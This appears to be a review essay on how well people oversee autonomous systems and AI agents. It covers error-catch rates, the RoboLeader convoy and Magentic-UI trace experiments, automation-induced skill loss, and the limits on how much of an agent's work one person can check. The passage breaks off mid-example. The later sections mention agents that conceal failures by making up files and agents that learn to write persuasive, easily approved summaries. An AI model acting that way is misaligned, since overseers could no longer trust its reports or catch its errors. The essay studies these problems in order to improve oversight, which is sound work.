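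Freezing interrupts the work and is rarely possible outside a simulator. Wright and colleagues instead sent questions as messages from headquarters while the participants kept working. This is closer to real supervision, but participants can look up some of the answers, and answering distracts them from the task. A third technique, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people to rate their own awareness, so it is more like a satisfaction rating than like SAGAT.

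A commander could answer all three questions in the table correctly and still miss a bad decision. She might know that the robot is heading for the north stairwell, that it is going there to get a better radio signal, and that it will arrive in two minutes, but not realise that the stairs won't bear its weight.

Tests of simulatability ask people to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't seen, as Madumal and colleagues did with the StarCraft II agent. The cases have to be new so that people can't just remember what the system did last time. But an overseer who predicts well still has to recognise which of the predicted actions are mistakes. For example, a commander may correctly predict that the robot will enter a flooded basement without realising that it shouldn't.

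The error-catch rate is the measure closest to the purpose of oversight. Researchers collect or plant wrong decisions and count the share that the overseer notices. They have to know which decisions are wrong, which is harder for judgement calls than for arithmetic. They also need to include right decisions, because an overseer who rejected everything would have a perfect error-catch rate but be useless. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's right decisions and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong decision is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

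### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose the search robot makes 100 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and the commander judges them as follows:

| | Robot right (80) | Robot wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Commander accepts | 78 | 15 |
| Commander rejects | 2 | 5 |

She judges 83 of the 100 decisions correctly (78 + 5), but she would have scored 80 by approving everything without looking. Her error-catch rate is only 25% (5 out of 20). Her approval rate of 93% is the easiest number to collect, but it is even less informative because it doesn't distinguish good approvals from bad ones.

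Overall accuracy also rises when the robot improves, whether or not the commander does. Suppose a better robot makes only 5 wrong decisions in 100, and she still accepts 97.5% of the right ones and catches 25% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to about 94%. Approving everything would score 95%, so by this measure her oversight is now worse than no oversight.

That comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they usually aren't. A stricter commander watching the original robot might catch 12 of the 20 wrong decisions but also reject 12 of the 80 right ones. His accuracy would be 80%, lower than hers. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, her mistakes would do 152 units of harm (15 × 10 + 2) and his would do 92 (8 × 10 + 12).

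He isn't necessarily better at recognising errors. He may just be quicker to say no. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems like spotting a faint signal in noise, separates the two. Its measure of sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong decisions rejected) − *z*(share of right decisions rejected)

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For her, *d*′ is *z*(0.25) − *z*(0.025) = −0.67 + 1.96 = 1.29. For him, it is *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.15) = 0.25 + 1.04 = 1.29. They are equally good at telling right decisions from wrong ones, and differ only in how much suspicion it takes to make them reject one. An explanation could change either of these. If it makes an overseer more suspicious of everything, she will catch more errors without understanding the system any better.

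### Experiments on agent transparency

Many experiments on explanation and oversight use a model that Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed in 2014, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. It sorts what an agent could tell a person into three levels, to match Endsley's:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
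- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain it is.

A designer can provide these levels of information in any combination, whereas Endsley's levels of awareness build on one another, because a person can't foresee what will happen next without perceiving what is happening now. Providing all three levels of information doesn't guarantee that a person will reach the matching levels of awareness, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

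*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes one such experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. The first showed only Level 1 information, the second added the robot's main reason for its current action, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

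In SAGAT-style tests, participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included predictions than when it gave reasons without predictions. They also anticipated its future state better than with either simpler display. Their perception of the current situation stayed the same, and adding uncertainty information did not help further. Participants trusted the robot most with the display that included predictions, and reported no extra workload.

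This is good evidence that people can absorb information at all three levels. It doesn't show that they would have caught more of the robot's mistakes, because the display gave them no way to correct it. The wider evidence on situation awareness is mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies, nine of which measured situation awareness. Some of the nine found an improvement and others found no effect. One improvement, among operators in a nuclear control room, was measured with SART, so it may only mean that the operators felt better informed.

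*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested decisions directly. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

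Participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable as transparency increased. They took no longer to respond, and their workload did not rise. Operators should be able to catch the kind of errors used in this experiment by looking at the agent's reasons. If an agent reports that it chose a plan to save fuel, and the operator knows that the commander cares only about speed, she knows enough to overrule it. If the agent was wrong because of a fault in its own calculations, its reasons might sound just as sensible, and she would have nothing to compare them with.

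### When more detail led to more mistakes

Wright and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people would be less complacent, meaning less inclined to accept an agent's wrong suggestions, if the agent gave its reasons. In each experiment, 60 people recruited through a Florida university guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. An agent called RoboLeader suggested detours, which they had to accept or reject. Over three missions it made 18 suggestions, 6 of which were wrong.

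Participants always had enough information to find the right route themselves. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and headquarters sent messages confirming the hazards or reporting that they had cleared. The three groups of 20 differed only in the information RoboLeader gave them. One group received only a suggestion, another also received the reason for it, and the third received both, along with the age of the information behind the suggestion, such as one hour or six.

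In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route but not on the detour. The averages were as follows:

| RoboLeader gave | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Trust rating (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.10 | 58.55 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.70 | 54.40 |
| Suggestion, reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.70 | 61.60 |

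Giving people reasons raised the error-catch rate from 46% to 81% (p = 0.001). The overall score rose only from 78% to 87%, because two-thirds of the suggestions were right and nearly everyone accepted those. Reading the reasons did not noticeably slow people down.

Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit, and the error-catch rate fell back to 56%. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail created ambiguity, which participants resolved by deferring to the agent. For example, if RoboLeader reports a hazard and adds that the information is four hours old, the operator has to decide whether that is too old, and nothing on her screen helps her decide. The result is only weak evidence that long explanations are harmful in general, because this group received just one more fact than the other group given reasons, and didn't know how to use it.

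A designer who relied on the ratings would have made the wrong choice. The group that received reasons without ages caught by far the most errors, but it gave RoboLeader the lowest trust scores, significantly lower than those of the group that also saw ages. It also found RoboLeader less usable than the other two groups did. These participants had apparently become more critical of the agent, as overseers of an unreliable agent should be.

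Situation awareness was also an unreliable guide. Projection scores tended to rise with each addition to RoboLeader's messages, and participants who saw the age of the information perceived more of their surroundings than those who saw only reasons. Yet they also accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues suspect that these participants noticed more around them because they were neglecting the routes.

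Participants also varied more than the averages show. Eight of the 60 accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had received no reasons. Seventeen accepted none, and 15 of those had received reasons. An organisation choosing one person to supervise a system can't tell from a group average how likely that person is to accept wrong suggestions.

In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the detour as well. RoboLeader's reasons became longer to match, and covered every hazard on both routes and how much weight it gave each one. This time reasons made no significant difference:

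| RoboLeader gave | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.20 |
| Suggestion and reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.30 |
| Suggestion, reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.40 |

With the fuller map, people who received no reasons caught 83% of the errors, about as many as people with reasons had caught in the first experiment. But they also rejected nearly a third of the right suggestions, compared with 7% among people without reasons in the first experiment. Treating each group's averages as the record of a single overseer gives a rough value for *d*′. Among people without reasons, it was 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, so the fuller map seems mainly to have made them readier to reject suggestions, not better at telling good ones from bad. Among people who received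 reasons in the first experiment, it was 2.2, so reasons seem to have improved that ability.

The improvement did not recur in the second experiment, however, where *d*′ was about 1.5 even with reasons. The longer reasons may have been too much to take in alongside the other tasks, or have repeated what the map already showed. With 20 people in each group, chance could also explain much of the difference between the experiments.

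### Overreliance and the cost of checking

Most experiments like these have favoured transparency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency typically helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, though some studies found no benefit, or found that it biased people towards agreeing. In research on AI assistants, however, explanations often fail to improve people's understanding, their decisions or how appropriately they rely on the AI, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*.

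In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. An explanation that does only this leads overseers to accept more good decisions and more bad ones. Overall accuracy may even rise, because most of the advice is good, while overseers catch a smaller share of the errors.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2023. They argued that people who over-rely on a system are often making a reasonable choice to skip checking when it seems to take more effort than it is worth. If so, explanations that make checking easier should reduce overreliance, and the researchers found that they did.

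Suppose a developer expects one in five of her agent's results to be wrong, and she will lose an hour later for each error she misses. A check that catches every error saves her an average of 12 minutes per result (0.2 × 60).

- If checking takes 20 minutes, she will be better off trusting the agent.
- If the explanation takes her straight to the evidence and cuts the check to 2 minutes, she should check.
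- If the explanation only argues that the result is right, checking still takes 20 minutes. The argument may also persuade her that just one result in 20 is wrong, in which case a check seems to save only 3 minutes, and she has even less reason to bother.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Explanations help people reject bad advice when they include a quick way to check the answer, and encourage people to agree when they only argue for it. Wright and colleagues' first experiment fits this account fairly well. When RoboLeader gave a hazard as its reason, participants needed only a few seconds to compare it with the latest message from headquarters. They could not make such a comparison with the age of the information.

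Tests can also measure whether an overseer improves on the system at all. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a system is right 80% of the time, a person alone 70%, and the two together 76%, the person benefits from the system but makes its answers less accurate. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a person will make a system more accurate. An overseer may still be useful for preventing a few very serious errors, which a measure that counts all errors equally would not show.

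### Following the trace of a computer-use agent

In the convoy experiments, people judged suggestions that were a line or two long. An agent built on a language model produces a much longer trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files. Its trace includes the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

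In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might in practice. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and try again. Even so, they and the agent together often ended up with the wrong result:

| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
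| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

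Some participants had doubts but did not act on them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. This seems consistent with Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's work against the benefit. The trace contained a lot of evidence, but participants found it wordy, repetitive, and hard to return to after turning to something else.

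The study also shows why error-catch rates can be hard to define. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes, but thought this was probably good enough. Others changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the options. If researchers count every departure from the original request as an error, they will record some missed errors where the overseer had chosen to accept the result.

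### Summaries that make an answer look reasonable

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter ways of presenting the trace. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. Each participant saw finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct, with the full trace available.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
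- The citation summary was a paragraph justifying the answer, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
- The specification listed what a correct answer required, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made along the way.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time per task |
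|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted wrong answers often justified doing so by saying the agent had approached the task sensibly. Participants did worst with the flowchart, which showed them that approach. An agent can follow a good plan and still misread a price, and a chart of the plan won't show that error.

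However, the percentages don't prove that the specification is the best design. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The percentages for wrong answers are also based on just 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, a difference of only six between the best design and the worst. Participants took longest with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, because it gave them the least sense of what the agent had done. They may have caught more errors because they were dissatisfied with the summary and checked the trace.

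On average, participants ranked the full trace last when asked which display they liked, but first when asked which would best help them check an answer. They seem to have known that it contained the details they needed.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. The new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the participant to the relevant passage and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. This is close to what Vasconcelos and colleagues would recommend, since the links should reduce the effort of checking.

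Twelve new participants judged four answers with the new display and four with a version of the ordinary one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks went with which display. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per task. They rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when people caught an error, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a spread of about 62 gives −0.65 after the correction, which slightly reduces the size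 of the effect.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken, when people caught the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

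The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary display, not from catching more errors. Each of the 12 participants judged two wrong answers on each display, so there were 24 errors to catch per display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of them (54%) with either display, but the new display helped them do so about 40 seconds sooner.

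The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary display, people who missed an error were about as confident as people who caught one (3.64 against 3.54). With the new display, people who missed an error were more confident than those who caught one (4.82 against 4.23). A doubtful overseer might ask a colleague or run the task again, but one who has just seen a column of green ticks probably won't.

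Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to this. They made the annotations by hand from the agent's own account in its trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. That choice is realistic, because an automatic version would probably have to rely on the same account, but it meant that the display repeated the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form.

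The links also led only to evidence that the agent had found. Participants tended to check the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Every participant complained that the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One pointed out that they could check individual facts, but not whether the search had been complete. If the agent never opened the page with the right price, the trace has no link to it. Listing assumptions helps with this, and participants liked it, but a person or a system first has to detect that the agent made an assumption.

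These results are provisional for several reasons. The participants worked for a technology company and knew about agents, so other users might do worse. They also knew they were looking for mistakes, and half of the answers were wrong, which should have made them more alert than someone whose agent is usually right. Many used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Newer agents may also make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to spot.

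The study's small size is a bigger limitation. The interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. Of the nine intervals the paper reports, only the one for the rise in confidence among people who missed errors excludes zero, and only by 0.01. With nine comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. It deserves attention mainly because Wright and colleagues found something similar among far more people: the participants who trusted RoboLeader most were not the ones who caught its errors.

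For comparison, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes an experiment on choosing unmanned vehicles, in which 73 participants each completed 150 missions. The researchers calculated that they needed that many people for a 95% chance of detecting the effect of transparency seen in their earlier studies, a standardised difference of 0.43 in decision accuracy. With 12 people, the chance would be only about one in four. Researchers would need a few hundred people to reliably detect an effect as small as 0.18.

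## Why more autonomy leaves less explanation that people can use

An autonomous system can produce plenty of explanation while its overseer understands less and less of what it does. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. More autonomous systems take more decisions for each minute of human attention.
2. Human attention does not grow to match.
3. People who stop doing a task lose the knowledge they need to follow an explanation of it.
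4. So the share of decisions that people understand falls as autonomy rises.

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the number of decisions can exceed what overseers can attend to. Researchers disagree about the results of experiments on whether overseers also lose knowledge.

### More decisions than one person can check

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent takes 1,200 actions an hour, and its overseer needs 20 seconds to read the explanation for an action and check it. If she does nothing else, she can check 180 actions an hour, or 15%. If she supervises five such agents, they take 6,000 actions between them and she can check 3%. In general,

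share checked = 3,600 / (agents × actions per hour × seconds per check)

To check everything one agent does, she would have to spend only three seconds on each action or find six colleagues to help. Better explanations might halve the time per check and so double the share of actions she can check, but adding a second agent would cancel the gain.

If the agent instead waits for approval, each action would take 23 seconds (three for the agent to act and 20 for the overseer to check), so the agent would complete about 157 actions an hour and she would check them all. If she then lets it run without waiting, she can check slightly more actions an hour than before, but the agent takes nearly eight times as many, so she understands a smaller share of what it does, though no less in total.

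The comparison also shows that the first premise doesn't hold for every autonomous system. A rover that plans its own route but makes one decision every ten minutes leaves its operator plenty of time. Decisions pile up when an agent works quickly without waiting, or when an employer gives one person several agents to supervise. Since people often adopt autonomous systems to get more work done per person, the premise will usually hold.

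Attention can also fail because too little is happening. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing on it changes. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Overseers could therefore miss an important explanation either because a busy agent gives them too much to read or because they have stopped watching a quiet, reliable plant.

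Bainbridge also saw a problem that extra staff would not fix. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why a person's judgement should determine whether its decisions are accepted.

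Bainbridge concluded that for operators to follow the details, the computer would have to use methods they understand and work at a pace they can match, even if this is less efficient. Making the computer easier to follow can therefore reduce the benefits of autonomy. In the example above, an overseer who insists on understanding every action gets 157 actions an hour instead of 1,200.

### The knowledge an explanation relies on

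An explanation is useful only to someone who knows enough to judge it. Suppose the search robot reports that it turned back because a concrete slab had shifted by two centimetres since its last scan. A commander who has worked in collapsed buildings knows whether that is alarming, but one who has only watched robots do the work may have no idea whether turning back was sensible.

Bainbridge argued that automation erodes two kinds of knowledge. One is the long-term understanding of how a process behaves, which people need to work out a response to something unusual. They develop this understanding by using it and seeing the results, and they find it harder to recall if they rarely use it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people understand and remember little of it without practice. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the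 job by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

The other is knowledge of what the process is doing now. An operator in manual control keeps predictions and half-made decisions in mind, and these take time to build up. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no time to prepare, so he must act on very little information. The system may also have masked a fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

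A commander who has lost track of the robot's mission can catch up with a few minutes and a good explanation, but a longer explanation won't restore lost expertise in judging floors and slabs. Bainbridge therefore mostly recommended practice. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, train on a simulator. She suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

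Her paper argues mainly from what psychologists and engineers already knew about operators, and it does not test how much any operators had forgotten.

### What happens when automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which people who have been supervising an automated task are worse at taking it over than people who have been doing it. In their experiment, intermediate levels of automation preserved situation awareness and manual performance best. Other experiments gave different results, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis.

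They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage, or if it also took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. They then used a correlation, Kendall's τ, to measure how closely this ranking matched the ranking of the results. τ is −1 if situation awareness falls with every step up in automation, +1 if it rises with every step, and 0 if there is no pattern.

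| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally went with better routine performance but worse performance after a breakdown, a pattern researchers call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The effect seemed to be much stronger when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation (τ) with the degree of automation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. If the effect is real, a search robot that maps a building and rates its floors would harm the commander's readiness less than one that also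 decides where to go, because she would still practise making that decision.

However, judging from the published correlations, only two of those six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown. Five experiments found that situation awareness fell, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The average effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) in a one-sided test for a fall.

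The meta-analysis is an even less direct test of whether people can follow explanations, because taking over a task by hand is different from reading a system's reasons and spotting the bad one. In all but four of the experiments, the participants were students, who had often learned the task shortly before. They could lose track of what was happening during a session, but they didn't have years of expertise to lose. The results are therefore relevant to Bainbridge's point about knowledge of the current situation, but provide almost no evidence about whether long-term skills fade.

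### The dispute over realistic work

The lumberjack effect may not apply to professionals in their normal working environment. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the trade-off with expert operators performing realistic control tasks in a full-scale plant simulator, and did not find it. Their doubts came from a series of control-room studies going back to 1997, which they described as a "road to disillusionment" in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

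Jamieson and Skraaning's objection goes beyond the result of one experiment. In reply to a critic, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. If so, a plant designer can't use a correlation from student experiments to predict what a crew will do during an emergency. Researchers would have to study crews' work in such systems directly and develop principles from what they find.

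In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that aspects of the simulator study's simulation, measures and results limited what anyone could conclude from it. They were defending their own meta-analysis, but their point is fair in principle. A study may find no effect because skilled crews cope well with automation, or because the experiment could not detect the harm.

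Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures for a nuclear plant let operators perform well with less mental effort but lowered their situation awareness. This supports the idea that people can do well with an automated system while understanding less of what is going on. It also suggests that the trade-off can persist in realistic tasks.

The most relevant control-room evidence on explanation comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which found that making automation more transparent helped operators when it controlled individual components of a plant. The benefit did not recur in a third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of procedures. This is what we would expect if transparency helps less as a system takes over more of the job. But one failure to replicate is not strong evidence,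 and the more autonomous system may have needed a different kind of display. Skraaning and Jamieson only advised caution about assuming that the transparency principle extends to agents.

So the third premise is plausible but not established. People sometimes lose track of an automated process, at least in laboratory tasks. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens to experienced crews, or how much a good explanation can make up for it.

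### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Its thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, checking facts and foreseeing side effects. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities this requires, including critical thinking, vigilance and knowledge of the task.

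They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt that these would solve the problem, because a person needs the same abilities to use an explanation. If using agents has made her less inclined to question what she reads, a clearer explanation could just persuade her more easily.

The paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from people who weren't supervising an agent. It cites an observational study suggesting that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies may have been losing skill, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. An observational study can't easily rule out other causes, and weaker connectivity during essay-writing doesn't show that a person would miss an agent's mistakes. For coding agents, the paper relies partly on developers' own accounts of boredom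 and distance from their code. Several of the studies it cites are by Passi.

This evidence suggests only that people may lose skills they no longer practise. Supervising an agent need not stop them practising. A developer who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes her own in the afternoon might keep her skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend regular work without AI, much as Bainbridge recommended a period of manual control in each shift.

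They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference is a good reason not to assume that adapting will be easy, but it isn't evidence that people will fail to adapt. Only studies that follow overseers over months or years could show whether they do.

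Training an agent on users' approvals could make the problem worse, because it can reward persuasion over accuracy. Tired users might approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and an agent that learned to write that way would encourage even quicker approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this loop as a possibility but don't show that it happens.

One of their remedies is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. If she misses several, her employer can give her a break or more training. Bainbridge thought that making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce that risk by revealing each planted error right away, so that the overseer doesn't count it against the agent. Planted errors also take up some of her attention. If 18 of the 180 actions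 she checks in an hour are tests, she can check only 162 real ones.

### Keeping records for later

A system can also record more explanation while people read less of it. If an agent stores its reasons, the overseer who checked 15% of its actions can review the rest when something goes wrong. The argument shows only that people don't read all the explanations in time, not that autonomy makes them unavailable.

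She can learn a lot about the agent by checking a small random sample of its actions. Suppose 60 of its 1,200 actions, or 5%, are wrong. A random sample of 180 would contain about nine of these. If she recognises them all, she can estimate that the agent's error rate is between about 2% and 8%. That may be enough to decide whether to keep using it or let it do more alone.

Reviewing a sample is not enough to stop a particular disaster. If exactly one of the 1,200 actions would delete a customer database, that action has only a 15% chance of being in the overseer's sample, and she also has to reach it before the agent carries it out. A complete record helps her find out afterwards why the database is gone. Checking a low share of decisions harms her ability to catch the system's next mistake much more than it harms her general understanding of the system.

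A sensible overseer would check the actions that matter most rather than a random sample. If only 60 actions an hour could do serious damage, she can check all of them in 20 minutes. This greatly weakens the argument, because the share of important decisions she understands could stay at 100% while the overall share falls. But this approach depends on identifying the important actions. A rule that flags every deletion will miss an agent that overwrites a file with an empty one, and an agent that sorts its own actions may misjudge the ones it has misunderstood.

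### What summaries save and what they hide

Summaries can make coverage look much better. If one summary describes 20 actions and takes 20 seconds to read, the overseer can read summaries of an hour of one agent's work in 20 minutes. Even with five agents, she could cover 60% of the actions instead of 3%.

A summary can cover an action without helping the overseer understand it, but even an imperfect summary can be well worth reading. Suppose the summaries reveal only half of the agent's errors. The overseer spends 20 minutes reading them and 40 minutes checking 120 randomly chosen actions, or 10% of the total. She will find 50% of the errors from the summaries and another 5% from her checks, compared with 15% if she spent the whole hour checking.

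The calculation assumes that she stays as watchful as before and that errors disappear from the summary by chance, and neither assumption is safe. A summary can make a wrong answer look reasonable, as with the Magentic-UI flowcharts. An agent is most likely to leave out an error it hasn't noticed, and its reasoning text may not show what drove the decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite work on agents that concealed failures from users, for example by making up a file they could not obtain. In such a case, the summary would describe a complete and successful job.

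The overseer can recover some of this by having a program compare the summary with the action log, as Yang and colleagues did with agents' reports. She would then spend her 20 seconds on a point where the two disagree, since a mistake is more likely there, instead of reading more of the agent's account of its own work.

### Explaining less to a person who is overloaded

Another way to save attention is to adjust the amount of explanation to the person's state. Margondai and Mouloua (2026) offer a mathematical theory of this in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*. They use "autonomy" to mean the user's feeling of control over her decisions, not the range of decisions a system makes alone. They suggest that an explanation prompts her to question her judgement, which uses mental capacity. When the load is too great, her sense of control falls until she disengages.

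If *A* is her sense of control and *I* is the amount of information she receives, its average rate of growth is

μ(*I*) = μ₀ − β*I* − γ*I*²

where μ₀ is how fast it would grow without explanations, and β and γ set how much the information drains it. If *I* stays constant, her expected sense of control after time *t* is *A*₀e^(μ(*I*)*t*), with random ups and downs around this average. Suppose μ₀ is 0.06 per minute, and β and γ are both 0.01. At *I* = 2 the growth is zero and her sense of control holds steady on average. At *I* = 3 the rate is −0.06, so after ten minutes it has fallen to about 55% of where it started. People with more working memory can tolerate a greater fall before they disengage.

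Margondai and Mouloua conclude that a system should explain more when the user feels in control and has little else to process, and less when the user is depleted. They report that this policy does better in simulations than explaining everything or nothing. But the simulations use the theory's own equations, so they can't show whether the theory is true of people. The first equation also assumes that information always slows the growth of the user's sense of control. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a short explanation could speed that growth by reassuring a confused user.

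Some of the theory's predictions are testable, such as that users who receive more information will disengage sooner, but researchers would need to choose their measures carefully. Margondai and Mouloua suggest taking it as a sign of disengagement when a user accepts fewer of the AI's recommendations. But in Wright and colleagues' first convoy experiment, people who saw RoboLeader's reasons rejected more of its wrong suggestions, so the best overseers might have appeared disengaged by that measure.

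The policy would also be risky for oversight, because the commander is most likely to be overloaded when several things go wrong at once, which is when a missing explanation could do the most harm. At such a moment, it is reasonable to shorten a message to "floor unsafe, send nobody", but not to leave it out.

### Explaining before and after the mission

Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to machines, proposed in 2021 that much of the explanation should happen before or after the mission rather than during it. People often automate a task because they are too busy to do it themselves, and reading a running explanation takes up some of the time and effort that the automation was supposed to save. Sometimes the explanation can't reach them during the mission, for instance when an enemy jams the radio or a spacecraft is too far away.

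In Miller's example, a supervisor and an agent plan a reconnaissance mission together:

1. The agent will travel to the search area during the first hour.
2. It will search during the second hour.
3. If it has found a target by then, it will watch it for another hour. If not, it will head for the exit point.

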